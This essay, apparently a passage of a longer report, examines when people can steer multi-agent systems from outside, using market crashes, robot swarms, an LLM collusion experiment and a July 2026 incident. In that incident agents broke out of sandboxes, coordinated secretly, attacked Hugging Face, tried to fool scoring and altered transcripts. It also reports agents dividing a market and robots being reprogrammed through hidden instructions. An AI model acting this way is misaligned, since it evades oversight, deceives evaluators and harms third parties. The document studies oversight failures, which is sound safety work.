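If each agent can run for 20 minutes and then needs two minutes of attention, one manager can handle 11 agents, because she can serve the other ten while one runs. Fifty agents would need five managers. To handle all 50 alone, she would need agents that could run for 98 minutes at a time, or problems she could solve in about 25 seconds.

These figures leave out the time it takes to recall what each agent was doing. If that adds a minute to every visit, the limit falls from 11 agents to seven. Researchers disagree about which way the formula errs. *Scheduling for Humans and Team Size Issues in Multirobot Supervisory Control* used mathematics and simulation, and reports that the largest manageable team was always at least as big as fan-out predicts, and depended on how much the times varied and the order in which the person served the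 robots. *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams* (2025), a dissertation that tested its own model empirically, found the older formulas too optimistic, because unattended time reflects both what the robot can do and how the person behaves. Goodrich is also an author of *Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025), which revises the formula to try to correct this. A firm deciding how many managers to hire is safer relying on the empirical work, which suggests treating 11 as a ceiling.

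The basic formula also works best when agents need help at different times. If all 12 steel buyers need the manager at once, the last one waits 22 minutes before she starts helping it. She may do better to deal with steel buying as a whole than to help each agent separately.

Fan-out concerns how many agents a person can serve, and Li and colleagues supply a formula for how far each agent should go between checks. Suppose each step is correct with probability at least *p*, given that all earlier steps were correct, and the manager wants a probability of at least τ that a whole stretch of steps is correct before anyone checks it. The longest stretch she can allow is

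L* = ⌊ln τ / ln p⌋

where the brackets mean rounding down. For *p* = 0.95 and τ = 0.5, that gives 13 steps. If the agents improve to *p* = 0.99, it gives 68.

Suppose each of the 50 agents takes 100 linked steps a day and each check takes two minutes. With a check every 13 steps, each agent needs eight checks a day, or 400 in total, which take more than 13 hours. With a check every 68 steps, each agent needs two, and the manager can finish in three hours and 20 minutes. But a target of 0.5 is lenient, since up to half of all stretches could contain a mistake. If she raises it to 0.95, even agents that get 99 percent of steps right can go only five steps between checks, and the checks would take her 33 hours a day.

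Frequent checks are not always worthwhile, even by Li and colleagues' own figures. They consider a task of 100 steps at *p* = 0.95, with checks that correct an error 99 percent of the time. With eight checks, the chance that at least one of them leaves an error uncorrected is at most 3.8 percent. With a single check at the end, the chance that an error survives is at most 1 percent. The two figures measure different failures, and a later check may repair what an earlier one missed. Still, if a final check can repair everything, there is no reason in their model to check earlier. But some steps can't be undone, so Li and colleagues recommend a check before any serious irreversible action. For the purchasing agents, that means a check before they sign a contract, whatever step that is.

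The formula also depends on what counts as a correct step. Anyone who judged the steel buyers one by one would set *p* close to 1 and hardly ever check them, even during the scramble. Chin and colleagues cover this case by making it a condition for control that the goals of a system's parts fit with one another as well as with the goal of the whole. Each buyer's goal of buying early fitted the firm's aim of saving money but conflicted with the other 11 buyers' goal of doing the same.

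### Conditions that evidence can test

If these arguments are right, a person outside a multi-agent system can usefully control it only under certain conditions. Trials and records of past failures can test each of them:

1. **Visibility:** What she sees differs whenever the situation calls for a different response. A firm can test this by staging a scramble and finding out whether she notices.
2. **Independent information:** Where the agents' own record can't settle whether something has gone wrong, she has reference information that can.
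3. **Means of action:** For each kind of failure she is responsible for, she has a response that changes what the group does without stopping everything else.
4. **Speed:** She can detect a problem, decide what to do and finish doing it before the harm becomes irreversible.
5. **Workload:** She can keep up even when many agents go wrong together.
6. **Understanding:** She can predict what a new rule or goal will do to the group more accurately than someone who knows only the instructions of the individual agents.

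## Where has steering from outside worked, and where has it failed?

Financial exchanges governed large numbers of interacting programs well before language-model agents existed, and they keep a record of every order. Their failures show fairly precisely what people outside the programs could see and how soon they could act. In experiments with robot swarms and language-model agents, researchers could also change one condition and compare the results.

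### A pause of five seconds

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices fell by about 5 percent in roughly five minutes and recovered almost as quickly. Traders were already nervous about Greece's debts, but no fresh news could explain the fall. Staff of two regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), spent months studying the trading records and released their findings on 30 September 2010 in the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie retold them for general readers in *The Five-Second Pause*.

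The trouble began with index futures, contracts whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. At 2:32 p.m. an investment firm started a program to sell 75,000 of them, worth about $4.1 billion. Each minute, the program aimed to sell 9 percent of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute, since a busy market can usually absorb more sales. High-frequency traders, whose programs trade within fractions of a second, were among the first buyers. But they usually set their programs to avoid exposure to the market as a whole, so from about 2:41 the programs also began to sell, often to one another. In one 14-second period, they bought and sold more than 27,000 contracts, while their combined holdings grew by only about 200.

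All this trading made the market look busy. In response to the 27,000 contracts traded in those 14 seconds alone, the selling program would sell nine percent as many, or 2,430, which was 12 times the number the high-frequency traders had taken on. The steel buyers' own orders misled them in much the same way.

The individual programs may not have looked unusual either. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, compared transaction records from 6 May with those from the previous three days and found that the most active high-frequency traders did not change their pattern of trading as prices fell. Someone checking each of them against its normal behaviour would have had little reason to step in.

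The Chicago Mercantile Exchange, where the futures traded, was watching the whole market. Many traders leave stop orders, which sell automatically once the price falls to a set level. Each sale can push the price down far enough to trigger the next stop order. The exchange had software to detect such cascades, and at 2:45:28 it paused trading for five seconds. According to testimony from CME Group, the exchange's owner, buyers were bidding 1,056.50 when the market reopened, and the price rose to 1,097 within three minutes.

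CME Group (2010) credited the pause with the rally, and MacKenzie agrees that it worked. CME had an obvious interest in saying so, and nobody can test whether low prices would have attracted buyers without the pause. Still, the explanation is plausible, because the price had been falling for more than four minutes and turned within seconds of the pause.

People at the exchange had decided beforehand what to look for and what to do, and a program carried out their decision, so nobody there had to understand the crash while it was happening. The exchange could stop the selling but not make anyone buy, so the recovery depended on people and programs inside the market.

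In the stock market, stopping the trading programs made matters worse. Many firms had set their programs to shut down after an unusually large price movement, and others had people watching who could press a stop button. MacKenzie describes systems shutting down and people pressing those buttons across the United States, some because they feared they had missed news of a catastrophe and others because they suspected faulty data. So many orders disappeared that there was practically no market for some companies' shares. Shares in the consultancy Accenture fell from about $40.50 to one cent, and those in the auction house Sotheby's jumped from about $33 to $99,999.99.

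Each firm in the share market had a sensible reason to stop trading, but together they removed the buyers and sellers that everyone else relied on. In the futures market, the exchange stopped everyone at once and restarted them together. A firm that gives each of its agents a separate supervisor and stop button could repeat the share market's failure, even if every supervisor used good judgement.

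### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Knight Capital, a broker that accounted for about a tenth of trading in American shares, needed a pause in its own trading on 1 August 2012. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes what went wrong. Knight accepted the order without admitting or denying its findings.

Knight was installing new code on eight servers that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. A technician missed one server, which still contained a program that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused the switch that had once activated that program. The program used to stop when a customer's order was complete, but in 2005 Knight moved the function that counted completed shares and did not retest the program. When the market opened, the old program ran on the eighth server and kept sending orders for shares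 that Knight's customers had already bought or sold.

In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy, and had sold another $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. It lost more than $460 million, or about $10 million for each minute the fault lasted.

Staff at Knight had several chances to notice the problem. Starting at about 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent them 97 emails that mentioned the old program by name, but the emails were not designed as alerts and staff generally did not read them. When the market opened at 9:30, senior staff saw a large position building up in an account with a limit of $2 million. But their screen did not display the limit, and its figures lagged when trading was heavy. The account collected trades from several sources, so nobody could quickly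 tell where these trades came from.

If the unwanted position grew at a steady rate to its final size of $6.65 billion, it passed the $2 million limit in less than a second. That was too fast for a person to enforce the limit, even with a perfect display. An automatic control could have enforced it, but Knight had not connected one to the account.

The staff then tried to repair the system while it was still trading by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which activated the old program on those servers too. They had the authority and technical means to change the system, but they misunderstood the fault.

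Stopping the orders would have required much less understanding than repairing the servers. The SEC found that Knight had no procedures for such an incident and that its technicians needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. It also found that Knight had no adequate way to compare the orders leaving the servers with those entering them. Such a comparison would have revealed the problem, though not its cause, because 212 orders went in and millions came out.

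The case is limited evidence about multi-agent systems, because it began with a fault in one server rather than with emergent behaviour, and a second technician checking the installation could have prevented it. Knight had also received a warning in October 2011, when a trading desk used leftover test data to quote prices and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that problem but did not broadly review whether its controls could stop mistaken orders from other systems.

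### Do trading halts calm markets or hasten panic?

Exchanges also use market-wide circuit breakers, which halt trading in all American shares after a large fall in prices. The halts studied here lasted 15 minutes. Critics worry that the prospect of a halt draws prices toward the level that triggers it, which is called the magnet effect. If trading will stop once the market is down 7 percent, someone who needs to sell has a reason to do so at 6 percent. Those sales make the halt more likely, which gives others a reason to sell early too.

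*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) uses a model to compare a market that has a circuit breaker with an otherwise identical one that does not, which nobody can do with a real market. In the model, as prices approach the level that triggers a halt, they swing more violently, trading increases and a halt becomes more likely. According to MIT Sloan's account of the research, the mere presence of a circuit breaker also generally lowers prices. Chen and colleagues report that market data support the model's predictions.

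The clearest failure was in China. Its new circuit breakers stopped trading on 4 and 7 January 2016, and the authorities suspended them on 8 January. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* concludes that the breakers failed to stabilise the market, slowed its adjustment to new information and contributed to larger price swings.

In the United States, circuit breakers halted trading four times in March 2020, as the COVID-19 pandemic spread. Studies of those halts disagree:

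- *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* found that price swings and the gap between buying and selling prices grew immediately after trading resumed. But trading volume also rose, especially purchases of the stocks that had fallen most, and the study concludes that the halts helped to stabilise the market.
- *Circuit breakers and market quality* found that, on average, selling pressure eased and trading became cheaper after the halts. Traders also tended to hold back just before a halt, which is the opposite of what the magnet effect predicts.
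- The MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy observed that prices appeared to fall faster as they neared the trigger. It also quoted the New York Stock Exchange's report that prices stayed near the 7 percent mark for most of the rest of the day on three of the four days. On the fourth, 16 March, they later fell almost twice as far.

The first two studies differ on the cost of trading, perhaps because they measured different periods after the reopening. The accelerating price falls are weak evidence of a magnet effect, because a market collapsing for other reasons can look the same. All four halts came within ten days, during the same emergency. *A survey on the magnet effect of circuit breakers in financial markets* (Sifat and Mohamad, 2020) found that researchers still disagreed about halts after nearly three decades of work, and the studies of March 2020 have not resolved that disagreement.

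The design of a halt probably matters more than whether a market has one. Traders have much less reason to rush to trade before a five-second pause than before a 15-minute halt. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* finds, in a model, that a halt causes fewer side effects if it is triggered by price volatility rather than by how far prices have fallen.

The purchasing firm would face the same difficulty if it froze steel purchases once the day's orders passed 500 tonnes. Agents that knew about the limit and had instructions to buy early would have a reason to hurry when orders reached 400 tonnes. A short freeze whenever more than three agents placed steel orders within ten minutes would give them less reason to hurry and would interrupt a rush long before orders reached 500 tonnes.

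### Steering a swarm of robots

Traders choose whether to react to a halt, but the robots in a typical swarm follow rules about their neighbours. Each might move away from robots that are too close, match the direction of those nearby, and move toward any that are getting too far away. A swarm may contain hundreds of robots, so an operator can't direct each one and needs a way to influence the whole swarm.

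One way to steer a group from outside is to choose among the patterns it can maintain by itself. Iain Couzin and colleagues showed in 2002 that simulated animals following rules about how to respond to their neighbours can form a loose cluster, a rotating ring or a flock that moves in one direction. In 2014, Daniel Brown, Sean Kerman and Michael Goodrich applied the idea to a simulated robot swarm with two stable patterns. A small amount of human influence could switch the swarm from one pattern to the other, and once it had settled, it stayed there without further commands.

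Another way to steer a group is to guide a few members and let the others follow. In 2005 Couzin and colleagues found, again in simulations, that a small informed minority could lead a group to a destination even though the others did not know who was informed. Larger groups needed a smaller proportion of informed members. An operator who steers five robots out of 100 uses the same effect, keeping authority outside the swarm while acting through robots inside it.

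The operator can also change a parameter that all the robots share, such as the distance they keep from one another. Broadcasting one new value can make the whole swarm spread out. The purchasing manager does something similar when she changes one rule for all 50 agents. The disadvantage is that the same change reaches every robot or agent, including robots that were already in the right place.

An operator choosing a pattern must know which ones are possible, and this is hard to work out from the robots' rules. *Leveraging Human Feedback to Evolve and Discover Novel Emergent Behaviors* (2023) uses people's judgements to search for them. Four numbers control each robot, two for when it senses another robot and two for when it doesn't. If the two pairs are nearly the same, the robots hardly react to one another, so the search can discard that setting without running it. Five such filters removed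 slow, passive and otherwise unpromising swarms but kept all 12 known classes of behaviour. People's judgements then helped to train a program to recognise which behaviours were alike. The method finds possible patterns, but an operator still has to learn how to switch between them safely.

A command can also do harm by arriving too early, because a swarm needs time to settle after one instruction before it is ready for the next. Leaving a swarm alone for a while can therefore improve its performance, an effect that *Towards Bi-Directional Communication in Human-Swarm Teaming* (2018), a survey of the field, calls neglect benevolence.

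For example, suppose each command to turn adds 40 degrees to the spread of the robots' headings, because some react before others. The spread then halves every minute as neighbours match one another. If it passes 65 degrees, the robots lose contact and the swarm breaks up. These figures are invented, but they show how the same commands can succeed or fail depending on the interval between them:

| Command | Spread if one minute apart | Spread if two minutes apart |
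|---|---|---|
| First | 40° | 40° |
| Second | 60° | 50° |
| Third | 70°, and the swarm breaks up | 52.5° |
| Fourth | – | 53.1° |

At two-minute intervals, the spread never exceeds 53.4 degrees, however many commands the operator sends. An operator who sent an extra command to correct a rising spread would make it worse.

This complicates the fan-out calculation, which treats time without attention only as something a robot tolerates. The operator of a swarm should also wait a minimum time before intervening again. The survey suggests estimating this from the time since the last command and how well the swarm is holding its direction and staying together. The purchasing manager might face a similar effect if she changed the agents' spending limits again before they had finished reacting to the previous change, though the swarm research doesn't establish this for language-model agents.

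*LLM2Swarm* (2024) describes two ways of using language models in robot swarms. In one, a model writes the robots' control program beforehand, so people can check it before they deploy it. In the other, each robot runs a model and reasons as it goes. The paper warns that the second approach doesn't guarantee that the swarm will behave as intended, and that a user, or even another robot, might be able to reprogram robots by sending them messages with hidden instructions. Robots in the swarm could then steer it through the same channel as the operator.

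Most of this evidence comes from simulations and laboratories, where the operator's main concern is moving the swarm. An operator in a disaster has more to worry about. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), a report on such uses, argues that putting a human in the loop doesn't by itself give that person meaningful control. She needs to see what matters, know how uncertain the information is, and be able to contest and override what the swarm does. Her control also depends on how her organisation judges her decisions afterwards. If it blames her for every unnecessary halt, she may hesitate to stop the swarm when she should. The report also points out that the swarm's sensors and displays determine who appears to be in need and who appears to be a threat, so her overall view already reflects other people's decisions.

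### Fining agents that divide a market

In 2026 *Institutional AI*, whose design for public rules and sanctions was discussed earlier, compared two ways of governing language-model agents. One was a written set of principles, and the other was a set of rules that an outside program enforced. The paper tested both in a Cournot market, an economic model in which firms decide how much to produce and their total output determines the price.

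The experiment had two firms, each run by a language model, and two products. Each firm could make one of the products more cheaply than the other firm could. In the earlier study by Lin and colleagues (2024) that the experiment set out to reproduce, a unit cost 40 or 50 to make, and the price of each product was

P = 100 − Q/2

where *Q* is the total quantity that the firms produce. If both firms compete, each makes about 47 units of its cheaper product and 27 of the other. Both prices settle at 63.33, and each firm earns about 1,444 a round. If they divide the market instead, each makes 60 units of its cheaper product and none of the other. Prices rise to 70, each firm earns 1,800, and customers pay more for less.

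The division lasts only if both firms hold back, since either could earn another 200 in a round by selling 20 units of the other's product. The agents could not send each other messages, but they saw the market's recent history and kept notes on their plans from round to round. Lin and colleagues had found that language models divided the market under these conditions without being told to.

The researchers ran the market under three regimes. In the first, the agents simply tried to maximise profit. In the second, their instructions included a constitution that forbade collusion and dividing the market. In the third, a program that used no language model checked the firms' output for signs of collusion, such as each firm specialising in one product. It could issue a warning, then a fine of 35, 75 or 100 percent of a round's profit, and finally a suspension. Firms that returned to competitive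 behaviour could regain good standing.

The researchers paired three models, GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, with themselves and with each other. Each of the six pairings played 15 times under each regime, for a total of 90 runs per regime. The researchers graded collusion from 0 to 4 by comparing specialisation and market concentration with the levels expected under competition.

| Regime | Average grade | Runs with strong or severe collusion | Runs with severe collusion |
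|---|---|---|---|
| No governance | 3.10 | 71.1% | 50.0% |
| Written constitution | 3.02 | 68.9% | 44.4% |
| Enforced rules | 1.82 | 24.4% | 5.6% |

The constitution made little difference on average, and GPT-5 Mini colluded more with it than without it. The enforced rules reduced collusion in all six pairings, but this required frequent enforcement. The program took action in 81 of the 90 runs, imposing 427 fines, 303 warnings and only 12 suspensions.

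The size of the fines helps to explain the difference, since the constitution set no penalty for colluding. With the figures above, dividing the market gains each firm 356 a round, while a 35 percent fine on a profit of 1,800 costs it 630. A firm therefore earns more by competing if the chance of a fine is above 56 percent. With a 75 percent fine, that threshold falls to about 26 percent.

However, the experiment doesn't show that fines alone caused the improvement. In the third regime, the agents also received a notice every round with their current status, the possible penalties and advice on how to recover. The constitution gave them no feedback on how they were doing. A fourth regime, with the same notices but no fines, would help separate the two effects.

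The researchers also counted lower specialisation and market concentration as success, which is close to what the program penalised firms for. Combined profits fell by about 16 percent, from 79,829 to 66,815, but this doesn't prove that customers paid less, because the program deducted its fines from the firms' payoffs. The researchers warn that agents might learn to stay just inside the thresholds. They also note that two firms with no contracts, private information or direct communication make a very simple market.

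The controller in this experiment was outside in several senses. It produced nothing, judged the agents by their output instead of their explanations, and could punish them. It was also a program, which fits the earlier conclusion that an outside controller need not be human. People wrote its rules and adjusted the penalties in trial runs, then left it alone. The experiment is therefore good evidence for enforcing rules that people set in advance, but it provides little evidence about whether a person could have steered the market while it ran.

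### Changing a group from within

A small group of participants can sometimes do what the written constitution could not. Ariel Flint Ashery, Luca Maria Aiello and Andrea Baronchelli tested this in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2024; journal version 2025). Pairs of language-model agents repeatedly chose names from a list and succeeded if their choices matched. Each agent had information only about its own recent encounters, yet the group settled on a single name.

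The researchers then introduced a committed minority, agents that always used a different name. They counted the old convention as overturned once 95 percent of the most recent encounters had succeeded again, counting three encounters per group member. A group of 24 therefore had to succeed in at least 69 of its last 72. A large enough minority could switch the whole group to its name without authority over the other agents or the power to fine them.

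A simple calculation shows how a slightly larger committed minority can change the outcome. Suppose each ordinary agent uses whichever of two names it heard more often in its last five encounters. In a large group, if 16 percent of the agents are committed to the new name, its use levels off at about 23 percent of all choices, but with 17 percent committed, it spreads until practically everyone uses it. This happens because each agent that switches makes the others more likely to switch. Real language models don't follow such a simple rule, and the critical size in the experiment varied from model to model.

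The size of the critical minority also depended on which name the group already used. Groups tended to prefer some names to others, even when the agents had no such preference individually, so the researchers measured the critical minority separately for strong and weak conventions. For most of the models, they waited 30 rounds for a change. A smaller minority might have succeeded with more time, so their thresholds are the number of committed agents needed for a quick change.

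The committed agents took part in the game, but researchers outside it had chosen their goal. Someone outside a system can therefore steer it through participants, as an operator does by guiding a few robots. This works well for a convention because agents that switch lose nothing except the old name, whereas an agent that stopped colluding in the Cournot market lost profit.

Even there, an insider could have had a strong effect. If one of the two firms always produced the competitive quantities, the other would earn most by doing the same, and they would stop dividing the market even without fines. The committed firm would earn 1,444 a round instead of the 1,800 available from collusion, so someone would have to build it to accept the lower profit. It would also make up half the market, a much larger share than most committed minorities have.

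### What the successes had in common

The 2010 futures market and the Cournot market were governed in similar ways, though they had little else in common. In both, a program measured the whole group, using trades or output instead of the agents' own reports. It could also act on something all the agents depended on, either access to the market or the profit they earned from it. Knight's staff also saw a total, but it mixed several sources and was not connected to the flow of orders. In the share market, each firm controlled only its own participation, and nobody restarted trading for everyone at once.

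In both successes, pauses in trading also gave the controller time to act. The exchange stopped trading for five seconds, and the Cournot market ran in rounds, so the enforcing program could act before the next sales. Knight's staff had to investigate while the servers kept trading. The purchasing manager would probably gain more from software that briefly holds steel orders when several arrive together than from a faster way to read her agents' logs.

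The power to stop a system matters partly because using it requires little knowledge, but the right way to stop depends on the system. The five-second pause stopped trading across its whole market at once, while firms that stopped separately left few orders in the share market. Stopping the flow of orders would have protected Knight, though it would have kept some customers waiting. A robot swarm may do best if the operator stops sending commands and lets the swarm keep moving.

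None of these cases shows a person successfully steering a fast group of programs moment by moment. In the successes, people decided beforehand what to measure and how to respond. When people had to diagnose a fault during the event, as at Knight, they made it worse. The sample is small and uneven, since regulators investigate disasters more thoroughly than problems a trader notices and fixes.

Insiders had more influence than outsiders where the group's behaviour depended on what its members did or expected from one another. A committed minority could change a name that written instructions might not have changed, and only buyers could end the fall in futures prices. MacKenzie describes an older arrangement in which the New York Stock Exchange gave some insiders a duty to the whole market and the information they needed to carry it out. Its official market makers could see orders that other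 traders couldn't, and in return they had to keep trading with their own money when buyers and sellers were out of balance.

A minority of insiders would be less effective against the steel scramble. If two of the 12 agents refused to buy early, the other ten would still push up the price, and the two might get no steel. But a few committed agents could establish a convention about who orders first, if the others lost little by following it. A supplier that got its own agents into the group could use the same method, and the manager could not change those agents' instructions.

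## What could people see when OpenAI's agents began to work together in July 2026?

The purchasing manager at least knows that her agents affect one another. In July 2026, staff at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, were testing tens of thousands of agents they believed were working alone. About 1,200 of these agents found a shared channel and began to cooperate, and roughly 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI took nine days from the first break-in to work out that its own agents were responsible.

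Two accounts of the incident appeared on 26 August. OpenAI published a technical report and a shorter post, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two of the three investigators came from METR and the third from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

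### What the agents did

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit a given weakness in software. Each was supposed to work alone in a sandbox, a virtual computer cut off from the internet. But they could all reach an internal server that supplied software, and they worked out how to leave messages for one another there. Between 8 and 13 July they sent over 70,000 messages and files.

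Many of the agents had tasks that may have had no solution. OpenAI later found that the test's 898 tasks included 198 that none of its models had ever solved, and that these made up 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed in the channel. According to METR, the agent that set up the main channel had concluded that its task was impossible and left a request for help. Three hours after the first message, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages.

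The agents soon divided up the work. One gave out about a tenth of all assignments while it was active, and others risked failing their own tasks to get information for the rest. METR judges that the group achieved things that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably couldn't have done alone. Nobody had told these agents to cooperate, but OpenAI had trained its models to work together through an official tool in other settings, and it thinks the habit carried over.

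The agents spent most of their effort on cheating. They had read the published paper on the test and believed that a program would check their transcripts, the step-by-step records of what each agent thought and did, to see whether they had solved the task properly. OpenAI had no such program, but the agents broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the scoring worked so that they could get around the check they expected.

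The agents hardly considered real people in their reasoning. METR found that at least 20 percent of the agents were clearly interested in altering their own transcripts, and in the cases it saw, they always wanted to fool the automated scorer rather than a human. Some agents refused to take part in the attack, including one that wrote, "This is wild, multi-agent coordination, clearly infrastructure hacking". A few took destructive action to stop others from transferring private data. But of the 533 agents that had been using the channel for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90 percent soon joined in.

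The objections OpenAI quotes all appeared in agents' private reasoning or in their messages to each other. None went to staff, although a single report from an agent could have told staff that the channel existed. OpenAI has since expanded training that rewards models for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely.

### The signs that staff saw

OpenAI had tested the sandbox and assumed it would hold. Staff had also switched off the usual safeguards against dangerous hacking to measure everything the models could do. Without those safeguards, the isolation mattered more. Since the agents were supposed to be isolated, nobody seems to have had the job of watching what passed between them.

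OpenAI's records showed plainly what went wrong, but nobody was reading them. The transcripts included each agent's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works, and the server stored the agents' messages. OpenAI already had programs that monitored chains of thought in many training runs and in most of its internal coding work, but it did not run them on these tests. Li and colleagues worried about a different problem, in which a system's own record can't reveal what went wrong.

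No person could have kept up with the channel, which carried nearly ten messages and files a minute for five days. But almost any one of the messages would have shown that the agents were not alone, and staff did come across signs of this well before the attack:

| Date | What staff saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent exchanging messages with others and reaching the internet without permission | The observation did not reach the leaders who handled the July incidents |
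| 27 June | An alert about unusual scanning of the research network, which they traced to agents using the server as a message board | Let the test continue |
| 5 July | An outage of the server, then evidence that someone had gained administrator control of it | Took it offline, rebuilt it and restarted the tests on 7 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face's announcement that it had suffered an attack | Asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data |
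| 19 July | An alert about unusual requests involving access rights | Stopped the tests and, on 20 July, connected their agents with the attack |

The alert on 27 June came two weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face. The people who responded to the alert had found the channel and the agents using it, and they had the power to stop the test. OpenAI reports only that the on-call staff advised that stopping wasn't necessary.

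The response on 5 July was faster and firmer, but it treated the problem as a server fault. Staff closed the hole that the agents had used and rebuilt the server, which incidentally erased the messages. The first agents in METR's records started at about 21:00 UTC on 7 July, and by 16:01 the next day they had a new channel. The repair had stopped them from communicating for about 19 hours of running time. The model behind most of the activity had gone through part of its training while the earlier channel was open, and OpenAI later found that serious cases of unauthorised communication had become more common during that training.

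At Knight Capital, too, staff repaired the system without understanding the fault. OpenAI's staff had two days between the outage and the restart to investigate, but they had no reason to think the agents' messages mattered. OpenAI later wrote, in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, that it had at first understood the attack mainly as a security issue. A security team naturally asks which vulnerability an intruder used, and it can fix that vulnerability without asking why hundreds of agents were looking for one.

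### What ended the attack

OpenAI did not knowingly stop the attack on Hugging Face. At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped running at the same time. METR thinks some external process probably shut them down, but doesn't know why. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July.

Some agents went on breaking into OpenAI's systems until 19 July. These break-ins played no part in the attack on Hugging Face, but they set off the alert that led staff to discover it. By then staff had the agents' files, and they found Hugging Face passwords and access keys in them. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of these during its own investigation, in which it had also found the name of OpenAI's server. Neither company could have been sure of the connection from its own records, and each gave the other reference information.

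Staff took more than a week just to find everything that needed to be stopped. By 23 July, they had reported that every job using that family of models was shut down, but on 29 July they found and shut down another version.

### Three people and 1,300 transcripts

The three investigators from METR and Redwood had to reconstruct all this from outside, and they depended on OpenAI for nearly everything they saw. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. OpenAI answered their questions and gave them the contents of the main message channel and about 1,300 transcripts. They could not query the model that had done most of the work, because OpenAI had locked it away. OpenAI could also remove confidential material from their report, though METR states that, except where the report notes otherwise, it removed nothing important to the conclusions.

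They could see more with each visit. They began with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the break-in. On the third visit they received 1,196 transcripts, some of which they already had, covering agents that had used the channel, whether or not those agents had attacked anyone. They then learned that a word that kept appearing in the messages was the name of an agent, one of the main organisers. They had previously thought it was the name of a project phase.

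To test whether anything was missing, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. They concluded that they had a bit over 90 percent of the agents' activity in the channel.

The investigators also found that agents had tampered with some of the evidence. In at least 96 transcripts, about 7 percent, an entry did not match what the agent had done. All the cases they found were small experiments and easy to spot. In one, the recorded output was the word "SPOOFTEST". The investigators looked for subtler changes and found none, but couldn't rule them out, since a good forgery would be hard to see.

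OpenAI gives a more reassuring account, stating that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its scoring programs and monitors ultimately receive. The two accounts could both be true if they refer to different logs. But METR found altered entries in the transcripts that OpenAI had supplied, and outside readers had to rely on those transcripts.

The investigators could not read the transcripts themselves. Many were millions of tokens long (tokens are the words and fragments of words that a model processes). One million tokens is about 750,000 words, which would take a person about 50 hours to read at 250 words a minute. So the investigators gave most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 of free credit from OpenAI. Sol was also one of the two models involved in the incident, running about 5 percent of the agents.

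The regress of oversight arose here in practice, because Sol's agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, more than three people could check. The investigators caught some serious errors, including a large amount of data missing from an early chart and differences Sol had made up between two sets of transcripts. They also found that Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about.

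In one case, an agent used stolen access to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's code and gave it a harmless-looking description. The Sol agent that reviewed the transcript did not make clear that this was deceptive. The investigators then had a second Sol agent review the case, and it made the judgement worse by suggesting that the first might have been too harsh, because the other agents in the channel had approved the change.

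METR's investigators reported that they noticed no outright lies from Sol, but they were not confident they would have detected any. They also worried that reading about agents that colluded might encourage Sol to do the same. They thought a competent human with enough time would have avoided most of Sol's errors, but that they could not have done the work in the time they had without AI. A model from another developer would at least not have been a participant, although it might have shared some of Sol's blind spots.

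Some of their findings are more reliable than others. The figure of 1,200 agents comes largely from a simple text search for transcripts that mention the channel, and much of the timeline matches what OpenAI and Hugging Face found separately. The figure of 700 attackers and the descriptions of the agents' motives depend more on Sol's judgement.

### A faster way to stop

OpenAI has since changed how it monitors and stops agents. It now requires chain-of-thought monitoring whenever it trains or tests a tool-using model at least as capable as Sol. If a monitor raises one of the most severe alerts, on-call staff must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Under its incident plans, staff may also have to escalate unauthorised coordination between agents, a requirement that might have changed the decision on 27 June.

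In August, OpenAI paused some of its training to strengthen these defences. It paused again from 20 September until 1 October, this time halting the training and testing of its most capable models, after a research model found a gap in its restrictions and gained limited access to the internet. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reported that the kill switch had also failed.

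*Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes training without live internet access and a new OpenAI system that can stop a job's output within 35 seconds. OpenAI's *Control Room* explains that this system tracks every job in which a research model produces output, so staff no longer have to hunt for the jobs they need to stop. If the system itself fails, the models' output stops without anyone having to notice the failure first, which is a sensible answer to one small part of the regress of oversight.

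The 35 seconds start when someone decides to intervene, and in July it took much longer to reach that decision. Eight days passed between the break-in at Hugging Face and the alert that led to the discovery. Even a switch that took an hour to work would have added little to that delay.

Staff may still take too long to decide what to do about some incidents. OpenAI aims to notify them within 30 minutes of a monitor flagging a problem, and they may then take another 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm. On 11 July, agents posted working credentials for Hugging Face's systems 26 minutes after first getting in. To prevent that, the monitors would have to react to the preparations.

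OpenAI estimates that the monitors it had in August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. But it had improved those monitors using what it learned from this incident, so the estimate is weak evidence of how they would handle a different one. Better evidence comes from *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published in October, in which OpenAI reports that it set its strongest models to attack the systems where it trains and tests its models. The attacking models found new ways to reach the internet and to communicate across tasks that were supposed to be isolated.

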